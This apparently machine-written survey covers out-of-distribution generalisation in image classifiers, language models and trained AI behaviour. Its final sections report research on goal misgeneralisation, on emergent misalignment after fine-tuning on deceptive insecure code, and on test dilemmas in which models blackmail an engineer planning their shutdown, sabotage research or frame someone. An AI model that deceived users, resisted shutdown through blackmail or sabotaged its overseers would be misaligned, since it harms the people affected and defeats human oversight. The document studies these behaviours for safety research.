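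The clearest exception was Camelyon17, where the results did not follow a precise line. Camelyon17 is a collection of breast cancer tissue images, and its test images come from a hospital that contributed no training data.

### Where the relation weakens or reverses

Later measurements have confirmed the line for some shifts. *CNS-Bench* (2025), which changes images gradually, finds that larger networks lose less accuracy after a shift. Their higher accuracy before the shift explains this advantage. In one family of networks, after adjustment for that accuracy, larger size was associated with lower accuracy after the shift (correlation −0.36).

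The line can also hide opposite trends within one test set. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each of several datasets and recorded which shifted test examples each model classified correctly. They then searched for a subset of these examples on which models with higher accuracy before the shift tended to have lower accuracy. They chose the subsets using some models and measured the correlation on others, so that the results would not depend on quirks of the models used in the search. The table shows the largest subsets with a correlation below −0.3.

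| Task and shift | Shifted test examples | Size of the subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Toxic comments, other demographic groups | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumours in tissue, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Objects, another photo collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tumours in tissue, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wild animals, new camera location | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
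| Objects, sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 on the full test set but −0.60 on the 55,000 images. The other 16,433 images must therefore have had a strong positive trend, with differences between models large enough to outweigh those on the 55,000. Models that did better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lung lining.

The researchers searched for subsets with this property, so finding them does not show that a real deployment would ever consist of such cases. But the subsets are not simply hard examples, since the correlation was close to zero among the most frequently misclassified images. Random subsets kept the positive trend. Salaudeen and colleagues also softened their conclusion between preprint and publication, from saying that the positive correlation "is often" an artefact of averaging to saying that it "can be" one.

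The choice of benchmarks may also make the line look more general than it is. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on misleading cues, and prove that the line disappears under those conditions. Most leading benchmarks still show the line, so they argue that these benchmarks do not test for such reliance. They recommend datasets in which an outside event, such as a pandemic, has changed the cues.

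Other studies identify conditions under which the relation fails. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) points to noisy data. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) studies data from several sources when the share of each label within each source changes. Across five training runs, worst-group accuracy before the shift did not predict worst-group accuracy after it, but the size of the shift did. With only five runs, which probably differed little in accuracy before the shift, any correlation would be hard to detect.

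*Data Curation Matters* (2025) explains that predicting with the line requires knowing its slope and position as well as the model's ordinary test score. Estimating the slope and position requires labelled data from the shifted distribution and several models tested on it. The word "spurious" in the paper's title refers to such predictions for models trained on uncurated text embeddings.

### Shortcut features

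A shortcut feature is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not after the input distribution shifts. Cows usually stand on grass in photographs, so a classifier can do well by recognising grass but then fail on a photograph of a cow on a beach.

*Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) shows how a model can fail on a new domain, using an example with four yes-or-no features. Only one feature has the same relation to the label in every domain, but within each of the two training domains, a shortcut feature predicts the label better. A linear model trained on both domains put most of its weight on two shortcut features. It classified 97% of the training examples correctly but only 57% of examples from a third domain.

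Here the shortcuts were the better predictors, but classifiers also use shortcuts when a fully reliable feature is available. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) traces this to two kinds of skew in the training data. One of these, geometric skew, arises when most training examples follow the shortcut. A classifier can then use the shortcut for those examples and memorise the few exceptions, which may take smaller weights than using the correct feature for every example.

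The statistical skew concerns the speed of gradient descent, and a single step is enough to illustrate it. Let the reliable feature be $x_1 = 0.5y$ for every example, and let the shortcut $x_2$ equal $y$ for 90% of examples and $-y$ for the rest. With the usual logistic loss and a start at zero, the first step makes each weight proportional to the average of $y$ times the feature:

$$w_1 \propto 0.5, \qquad w_2 \propto 0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$$

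When the two features conflict, the reliable one contributes $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ to the score and the shortcut contributes 0.8 in the other direction, so the classifier gets all of these examples wrong. Its accuracy is 90% on the training distribution and would be 10% if the shortcut's relation to the label were reversed. Further steps correct this, but progress slows because examples the classifier already gets right contribute less and less to the slope.

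### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) popularised the term "underspecification" for a training procedure that can return many models with equally good test scores but different behaviour in deployment. The linear model with two weights and one example is a small case of this, since the weights (1, 2) and (5, 0) fit the example equally well but give different predictions on other inputs. A larger test set from the training distribution does not help distinguish the models if they differ only on inputs that are rare or absent in that distribution.

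Miller and colleagues trained networks of many designs on tissue images from Camelyon17, using different random starting points. Among models with about 95% accuracy on images from the training hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The range remained wide when they averaged each design over ten training runs, so the random starting points were not the only cause. Strongly varying the training images, for instance by altering their colours, reduced the differences but did not remove them.

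Part of the spread may come from the test set. Many of its images are small patches of the same slides, and a model that misclassifies one patch will probably misclassify its neighbours. As with the digits from only 100 writers, the test set therefore has far fewer independent cases than images. Miller and colleagues imitated this with CIFAR-10 by building a test set from many altered copies of a few photographs, and accuracy after the shift became much more variable.

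### Training on several environments

One way to detect a shortcut is to collect training data under several conditions, or environments, and look for cues whose reliability varies between them. Researchers often test this with coloured digits, where colour predicts the label better than shape does, but less consistently across environments. In a simplified version, colour gives the right label 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, and shape gives the right label 75% of the time in every environment. The table shows the error rates of two classifiers, one that uses only colour and one that uses only shape.

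| Cue | First environment | Second environment | Extrapolated | Colour reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 10% | 20% | 30% | 90% |
| Shape | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Ordinary training on the pooled data selects colour, which has an average error of 15%. Minimising the worst error over the two environments also selects colour, because its worst error is 20% and shape's is 25%. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* proposes extending the trend between environments. Weighting the second environment by 2 and the first by −1 gives a hypothetical third environment where colour has an error of $2 \times 20 - 10 = 30\%$ and shape is the better choice. A simpler version penalises differences in risk between environments, which also favours shape if the penalty is large enough.

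The method finds the shortcut only because colour was less reliable in one environment than in the other. If colour had been right 90% of the time in both, nothing in the data would have shown that it was a shortcut. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) tested the effect of adding an environment. When colour in the added environment had the same link to the label, only weaker, the methods still failed on reversed colours. When the added environment itself had reversed colours, most of the gap disappeared, so the choice of environments can matter more than their number.

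Methods that only look for stable relations do not help with pure covariate shift, because the relation between the whole input and the label is already the same in every environment, so these methods rule out no cue. Equalising the risks across environments can help by forcing a small model to fit inputs that are rare in training. It can also do harm when the labels in one environment are unavoidably noisy, because a model can then equalise the risks by doing worse in the others.

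On realistic data, the gains have been small. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared nine algorithms on seven image datasets with several environments each, and found that carefully implemented ordinary training on the pooled data matched the best published results. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most of the earlier reported gains to inconsistent evaluation. Settings such as the size of the penalty are also difficult to choose. Choosing them by accuracy in the test environment uses labels that are supposed to be unavailable, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz regard an algorithm as incomplete without a rule for choosing them.

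Medical data gave a similar result. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial shortcuts to patient data and reversed them in the test environment. Domain generalisation methods significantly outperformed ordinary training only when the shortcut was so strong that ordinary training relied on it completely and did worse than chance. Even then, they performed far worse than a model trained on data without the shortcut.

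Benchmark scores have since risen sharply, because newer methods start from networks pretrained on huge collections of web images. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, point out that it is unclear how much of this progress comes from better methods for using several environments. Pretraining data on that scale may already include images much like those in the supposedly unseen environment, in which case a high score would partly measure performance on familiar inputs.

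## How language models handle problems unlike their training data

Developers train large language models on trillions of tokens of text and code. When such a model solves a new problem, it may have succeeded because its training data contained many similar problems, or because it learned a rule that works far beyond those examples. Either would let it solve familiar problems, so researchers can distinguish the two explanations only by testing the model on problems that are clearly unlike its training data.

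### Why new problems are hard to find

Developers of leading models rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can't check whether it included a test problem or a near copy. Researchers call the leaking of test items into training data contamination. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) reviews some of the evidence. Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on new school mathematics problems written to match a popular benchmark than on the benchmark itself. On a well-known multiple-choice exam, changing the order of the answers lowered accuracy by up to 13%. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Voigt, Habeck and Giesen, 2026) mentions similar results for programming, where renaming variables or changing a problem's setting but not its logic caused large drops in accuracy.

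Some benchmarks use only problems published after a model's training data ends, so that data can't contain copies of them. But a new contest problem may closely resemble hundreds of old ones, and nobody can measure how closely without access to the training data.

Keeping the test secret does not fully solve this either. In the first two versions of ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks, the test taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The test puzzles were private and all different, but the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the series, argues in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that developers' training now densely covers the kinds of puzzle in both versions, whether on purpose or not. A developer can have a model invent and solve similar puzzles, train it on the solutions that a program has verified,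 and repeat the process to produce millions of examples.

The Foundation's evidence is a passage of reasoning in which Google's Gemini 3 matched the number 3 with green and 6 with magenta. ARC-AGI uses the same colour code, but the prompt didn't mention the code or the benchmark. This strongly suggests that Gemini 3 had trained on ARC-AGI material, though it doesn't show how much.

### Programs at a known distance from the training data

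Voigt and colleagues avoided these problems by training small transformers from scratch on data they fully controlled. They listed about 7 million arithmetic programs, such as $\sin(x \times x) + x$, each with at most six operations on a single number $x$. Each model received 1,000 input-output pairs from a program and had to write a program that reproduced all of them. They trained each model on a million programs and tested it on 1,000 others.

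The researchers measured the distance between programs in two ways, by the shape of their graphs and by the structure of their code. For each measure, they trained models on programs from a central region containing 80% of all programs, then tested them on new programs from inside and outside that region. The table shows the share of test programs that the models solved.

| What is new outside the region | Inside, one attempt | Outside, one attempt | Inside, ten attempts | Outside, ten attempts |
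|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 13.1% | 13.1% | 35.9% | 36.6% |
| Code structure | 18.8% | 13.0% | 41.6% | 30.5% |

New behaviour did not affect the model's first-attempt success rate, but new code structure reduced it by almost a third. The model takes a program's behaviour as input and produces its code as output, so it handled unfamiliar inputs well but did worse when the correct output had an unfamiliar form. Programs with unusual structures may also be harder to write even for a model trained on similar ones, and the comparison does not separate this difficulty from the effect of novelty.

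In a further test, the mix of test programs differed from the mix in training. The programs that the models solved were, on average, closer to their nearest training program than those they failed, the same pattern that Bonnasse-Gahot's image classifiers showed. Distance hardly mattered when every test program was close to the training data.

The choice of training programs also made a large difference. Models trained on programs with varied behaviour solved 30.5% of test programs chosen in the same way, but only about 10% of those chosen in other ways. Models trained on programs that varied in both behaviour and structure solved about 19% of each set of test programs. Larger models did better throughout, but the gap between familiar and new structures widened.

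Voigt and colleagues suggest that commercial models' high scores on coding benchmarks often come from interpolating between a huge number of nearby examples. That is possible, but their experiment is weak evidence for it because their models were tiny and wrote each program directly. Current models reason at length before answering and can often run their code to check it.

### Familiar problems in unfamiliar languages

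Sharma and Chopra tested commercial models on 80 programming problems, ranging from adding two numbers to classical algorithms. The best models solved all 80 in Python and JavaScript. Sharma and Chopra then gave the models the same problems in five deliberately strange languages that hardly anyone uses. The table compares the best score in each language with the number of public code collections tagged with it on GitHub, the main site for sharing code.

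| Language | Collections on GitHub | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100% |
| JavaScript | 648,084 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% |

The models had each language's documentation in the prompt, and in the best-scoring runs they could revise a program up to five times after seeing its errors. They solved only problems from the easiest quarter. Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised the average score by only 0.8 percentage points.

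Scarce training data is probably only part of the explanation. Befunge-98 had the highest score of the five, although Brainfuck and Whitespace are more common. The languages are also difficult by design, as Sharma and Chopra acknowledge. A Brainfuck program can only move along a row of memory cells, add or subtract 1, read or print a character, and repeat a block of commands. Even to add two numbers, it must first convert their digits from text, one step at a time.

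OpenAI's GPT-5.4 made different kinds of errors in different programming languages. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, 70% to 100% of its programs were not valid code. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, 15% to 20% were invalid, and the most common failure was a program that ran but gave the wrong output.

A follow-up study from June 2026, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming*, let models edit files and run code while they worked on problems in four of these languages. According to *The Metaprogramming Reflex* (2026), GPT-5.4 now solved 99.7% of the problems and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%. Instead of writing Brainfuck and Befunge-98 directly, these two models often wrote Python programs that generated the code, then tested and corrected those programs. When the researchers forbade this, performance dropped sharply.

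GPT-5.4's low scores in the first study therefore did not mean that it was unable to solve the problems. With tools, it could turn an unfamiliar task into a familiar one, much as sine and cosine features bring distant inputs back into the training range. But tools alone were not enough for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, which solved only 11.3% of the problems with the same tools. Written advice based on the successful strategy did little to help the weaker models.

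### Longer problems and new combinations

Length generalisation means success on inputs longer than any in the training data. A model that adds five-digit numbers perfectly but fails on six-digit ones lacks it, even though the longer sums only require repeating the same steps.

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of why this happens. The task is to recognise strings made of some zeros followed by the same number of ones, and the training sample contains every string of up to four symbols. Only 01 and 0011 qualify. The general rule fits this sample, but so does the rule "accept 01 and 0011 and nothing else", which wrongly rejects 000111. A learner that prefers the shortest fitting rule may choose the second, because a list of two short strings can take less space than a procedure for counting. If the training strings had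 up to 100 symbols, the list would need 50 entries, and the counting procedure would probably be shorter.

RASP-L, an earlier theory that Voigt and colleagues cite, similarly predicts that transformers generalise to longer inputs only if an algorithm that works at every length is easier for them to represent than a shortcut that depends on position.

Yang and colleagues then studied models that reason step by step. Such a model normally writes all its intermediate work into one growing text and can read the whole text before each new step. A recursive model instead opens a separate text for each subproblem and passes back only the answer. Many current AI systems use a similar design. The test problems were nested expressions in which only the last digit of each result counts, for example

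$$\text{add}(\text{square}(\text{double}(2)),\,1)$$

Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 16, which becomes 6, and adding 1 gives 7. The recursive model computes double(2) without the rest of the expression in its input.

For problems like those in training, theory predicts little difference between the two designs. Suppose that the correct rule has a description of $L$ bits. If a learner picks the shortest rule that fits $n$ i.i.d. examples exactly, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its risk is at most

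$$\frac{L\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

With 100,000 examples and a rule of 1,000 bits, this bound is 0.7% at 95% confidence. Yang and colleagues prove that a transformer that reads the full text can imitate the recursive model with a description that is longer by at most a constant factor, plus a fixed number of bits. If the description were three times as long, the bound would rise only to 2.1%.

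The two designs performed very differently on longer problems. Both used the same six-layer transformer and trained on the same expressions, whose written solutions had at most 595 tokens. The table shows the share of correct final answers, which would be about 10% with guessing.

| Length of solution, relative to the training limit | Reads the full text | Recursive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
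| 1 to 1.25 | 79.0% | 99.3% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 24.5% | 99.3% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 14.2% | 99.6% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 6.2% | 95.7% |
| More than 5 | 9.7% | 76.4% |

The recursive model did well because a long problem consists mostly of short subproblems like those in training. It was less accurate on the longest problems, where some subproblems were longer than any it had trained on.

To find out what the full-text model had learned, Yang and colleagues planted shortcuts in the training data. In one case, a value from deep inside the calculation always equalled the final answer. The full-text model got every ordinary test problem right, but when the planted value no longer matched the answer, its accuracy fell to 7.0%, and it gave the planted value 92.7% of the time. The recursive model could not see that value when it produced the answer, and it scored 87.3%. Five other shortcuts gave similar results,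 with the full-text model scoring at most 14.7% and the recursive model at least 86%.

A theorem links such failures to simplicity. Suppose the full-text learner's rule is shorter than every rule that fits the training data using only the current subproblem. Then the learner must get at least one subproblem from its training data wrong when that subproblem appears alone. If it got them all right, its rule would also fit the training data using only the current subproblem, so it could not be shorter than every rule that does.

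Yang and colleagues conclude that a model that can express more rules and see more text can do worse, because a wrong rule may be easier for it to learn than the right one. Training on more kinds of problems could still help, since examples that contradict the wrong rule would rule it out. The experiment also gave the recursive model a large advantage, because its training data included the division of each problem into subproblems. A model facing a new kind of problem would have to find that division itself.

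Larger models can also fail when a problem combines many familiar parts. Sharma and Chopra cite a test in which leading models had to identify whether a function was convex. The models' F1 score fell from about 1.0 when the function nested two simple operations to about 0.2 when it nested 100.

### Games without instructions

The third version of ARC-AGI, launched in March 2026, is one of the strongest tests of whether models can learn new rules. It consists of 135 small games on a grid of coloured cells. The player receives no instructions and has to discover both the goal and the effect of each control. The designers excluded words, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to make every game different. As one check, they treated two games as too similar if they could find a single program that solved both in half the length of two separate programs.

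The 25 public games are only a demonstration, and the 110 private ones are harder and have mostly different mechanics. A game was included only if at least two of ten members of the public completed it on first contact. Humans can solve all of the games in this sense, although an individual player may well fail some.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs to complete each level:

$$S = \min\left\{1.15,\; \frac{h}{a}\right\}^2$$

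Here $a$ is the player's number of actions and $h$ is a human baseline. A player that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25% on that level, and one that fails to complete the level scores 0. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, a player that completes only the first, using twice the baseline number of actions, scores 1.7% overall. The leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5% at launch, so they can't have completed much beyond the opening levels.

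| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The November figure for the standard setup comes from ARC Prize, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. ARC Prize's *Results*, which does not separate the two setups, lists 99.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

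In July, the official ARC-AGI-3 setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping that reasoning and summarising older material tripled the model's score. The current standard setup carries forward only the notes the model writes, while the adapted setup also preserves its earlier reasoning.

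ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares different amounts of reasoning. On the adapted setup, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every setting, including the one labelled "none". On the standard setup, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%. Memory of earlier work therefore mattered more than the amount of reasoning before each move. The adapted score is the better measure of whether Astra can work out new rules, since people also remember their recent thoughts. But the setup explains only part of the rise since March, because the best standard scores also rose, from 0.5% to over 70%.

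Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, so it did not win by trying everything. It kept notes on the state of each game and the effects of actions, using a compact notation of its own. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote small programs to simulate each game and plan moves.

Astra's training gave it a way of forming and testing hypotheses, which let it learn a game's rules from very few observations. Each action shows the model what happens next, giving it new data from the game it is playing, so these results do not mean that its training data determined the right answers for games unlike any in that data. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an openly available model that works the same way. It tests guesses with short series of actions and saves confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files. Without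 training on the test games, this system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of a competition run without internet access. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner scored 72.56% on the private games.

Developers may still have trained their models on many similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* warns against this, and a private test can't prevent it. But copying solutions from the public games would not be enough. In an early trial, researchers built a support system around Claude Opus 4.6 using only three of the public games. The system raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

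Models that did well on the older puzzles did not reliably do well on the games either. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but 7.8% on the games, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.8%. If training on similar games explains the later jump, that training must have taught methods that work on games with different mechanics, which would still be generalisation, but within a familiar kind of task.

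ARC Prize accepts that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world, and does not regard Astra's score as proof of general intelligence. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of language models, calls Astra impressive but thinks the key question is how robust its ability is. He expects such models to do best where a program can check the answers.

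### Proofs of open problems

Contamination cannot explain a correct proof of an open problem, because the training data contain no solution to copy. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus (OpenAI, 2026, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*). The same month, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the limits of approximate solutions to optimisation problems. Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, a theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

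AI systems also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a standard logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an internal model found the core algorithm with no human input. Many published results had assumed the hypothesis was true, so a model that repeated the assumptions in its training texts would have concluded that no such algorithm existed.

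These proofs are strong evidence against the view that language models can only retrieve or slightly vary known solutions. The proofs could still be new combinations of known techniques, but so could most human proofs. The models in Voigt and colleagues' experiment had trouble producing answers of an unfamiliar form, but Moshkovitz's comment suggests that current systems sometimes can.

Success at proofs does not require a low error rate, however. If each attempt at a problem had only a 1% chance of success, 300 independent attempts would produce at least one correct proof with a probability of

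$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$$

A proof checker, a program that verifies every step, can pick out a correct proof from a model's attempts. Published proofs therefore show that a model can reach a solution, but not how often it fails. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that current models can automate a field if they have enough background knowledge and the field provides exact feedback. Mathematics meets both conditions. A doctor who asks a model about an unusual patient has no such checker and needs the first answer to be right.

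A model could also do well in mathematics and poorly on other problems. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks. That month, on the standard setup, it scored 7.8% on games that members of the public had completed without any training.

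## How trained behaviour carries over to new situations

Developers also train AI systems to behave in ways such as being honest and refusing to help with serious crimes. They can train on only a sample of the situations a system will meet, and many dispositions fit any such sample equally well. If every training situation is a chat, a model that never helps with fraud earns the same reward as one that refuses in chats but helps when it has software tools.

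### A coin at the end of the level

An early demonstration of this problem used reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game whose character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. The 100,000 randomly generated training levels always had the coin at the right-hand end, so running to the end and going for the coin earned the same reward.

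When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places, the agent still skilfully reached the end of the level and generally ignored the coin. They call this goal misgeneralisation because the agent kept its abilities in the new situation but pursued a different goal from the one training had rewarded. The end of the level acted much like a shortcut feature in image classification.

How often such an agent gets the coin can be misleading, because some coins happen to lie in its path. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The small difference may come only from the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

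"Run to the end" is ambiguous, since the agent could be moving right or heading for the wall behind the coin. Langosco and colleagues tested this with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. But the critic, which estimates future reward during training, had learned a different rule from the same levels and gave its highest values just before the wall.

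When 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent pursued the coin much more reliably. Adding more levels with the coin at the end could not have had this effect, because those levels do not distinguish between the two goals. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that placing coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level during training was enough for an agent to collect them anywhere in the level.

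Variety of this kind worked less well in a maze game, where the agent had to find a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner, and the agent kept relying on location until that region was quite large. In another maze, they rewarded the agent for reaching a yellow line and then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Training had not determined whether colour or shape mattered, so the choice came from the agent's inductive bias.

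To distinguish a wrong goal from plain incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a recorded path $\tau$:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The quantity $p_{\text{agt}}$ averages over agents that pursue some goal $R$, and the second quantity averages over mechanical rules $d$ that pursue no goal. Both use $\eta$ as the prior weights. If the reward is low but $p_{\text{agt}}$ is larger than the second quantity, the agent has misgeneralised its goal. In a small grid world, paths to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for paths that got lost. The calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments.

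### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, can change a language model's behaviour on inputs very different from the new data. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant supplied code with security holes and did not mention them. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. Its answers included dangerous advice and claims that AI should rule over humans. The model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight selected questions and about 6% on a broader set chosen in advance. The original GPT-4o almost never did. Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment.

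According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an openly available coding model. It did not appear with two control datasets, one of secure code and one of insecure code that the conversation presented as educational. The second control shows that insecure code alone was not enough to produce the effect. The effect depended on what the code implied about the assistant, which in the harmful version was deceiving its user.

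*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found the same effect after fine-tuning on incorrect answers in many other domains, and after reinforcement learning. The effect also appeared in models that had never had safety training. This is evidence that narrow fine-tuning does not cause the effect only by eroding earlier safety training, although erosion could still add to it in models that have had such training.

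### Why the broad change is easy to learn

The leading explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a character the model can already produce. During pretraining, the initial training on a huge body of text, a model learns to continue passages by and about many kinds of people, including villains. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* identified a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a "toxic persona". Strengthening activity along this direction made the model more misaligned, and weakening it made the model less so. Fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless data, even on unrelated subjects, reversed the misalignment.

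In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of persona features in four open-weight models. Fine-tuning that made the models misaligned had strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation. When they strengthened single features in aligned models, up to 62% of answers became misaligned, and adjusting features in misaligned models brought the rate almost back to normal. They then searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

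A feature that researchers find in a misaligned model might be a by-product of the fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by extracting persona directions before any harmful fine-tuning and comparing their effects with those of random directions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activity on the test questions before fine-tuning predicted how aligned its answers would be afterwards. They also varied the learning schedule in search of a narrower solution, but none of the strong runs fitted the training data as well while staying better aligned elsewhere. There may still be a narrow solution that gradient descent did not easily find.

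The bias of gradient descent towards small changes suggests a reason. Suppose fine-tuning must raise a score for harmful output by 1. A persona feature has strength 3 in every context, and a coding feature has strength 1 on coding requests only. Starting from no change, gradient descent in a linear model finds the smallest pair of weight changes that satisfies

$$3w_{\text{persona}} + w_{\text{code}} = 1$$

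which is $w_{\text{persona}} = 0.3$ and $w_{\text{code}} = 0.1$. The persona feature supplies 0.9 of the increase, and it does so on every question, whether or not it concerns code. The narrow solution, (0, 1), fits equally well but requires a change about three times as large. Adding normal answers to ordinary questions would force $w_{\text{persona}}$ to zero and leave only the narrow solution. Real networks are much more complicated, but a strong existing feature could make the broad change cheaper in the same way.

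*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) offers a rival account, in which harmful fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep different characters apart. The paper proposes a test that combines harmful fine-tuning with a second objective, which preserves the original model's questionnaire answers for each character it plays. If the assistant still becomes harmful while the other characters stay distinct and stable, this damage is not necessary for emergent misalignment.

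### Training on cases and training on reasons

If narrow training can spread bad behaviour widely, it might also spread good behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Anthropic's Claude models. In Anthropic's earlier tests, models from several developers had sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model working as an office assistant learns from emails that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail the engineer.

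Kutasov and colleagues concluded that such behaviour came mainly from a gap in safety training, after also considering whether training had accidentally encouraged it. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of chats in which the model used no tools. In the dilemmas, it had tools and acted largely on its own, and it seemed to fall back on what it had learned in pretraining about AIs in dramatic stories. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

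The researchers then fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on several datasets. The table shows how often the resulting models misbehaved, averaged over three tests in which they could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions with ethical reasoning | about 29 million | 3% |
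| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users about their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the second row, every example showed the assistant turning down an opportunity to misbehave much like those in the tests, yet about two-thirds of the misbehaviour remained. For the third row, the researchers had the model write the examples with extra instructions about honesty, rules and uncertainty, then removed those instructions before training. These answers more often discussed the ethics of the situation instead of just ignoring the opportunity.

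The advice dataset was much less like the tests. The user faced the dilemma, the assistant only gave advice, and no tools were involved. Training on it still produced the same improvement as training on the large set of similar dilemmas, with about one twenty-eighth of the text. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on a broader automated audit. Training on similar dilemmas had improved scores on the original tests without a matching improvement in the audit, which makes those tests a worse guide to how the model behaves elsewhere.

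The quality of the advice made a large difference. In the last step of producing it, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. The rate of misbehaviour was 1% with this step and 19% without it. Both versions used the same kinds of situations, so the variety of situations cannot explain the difference. But the rewriting could change the recommendations as well as the reasons, so the result does not isolate the effect of the reasons.

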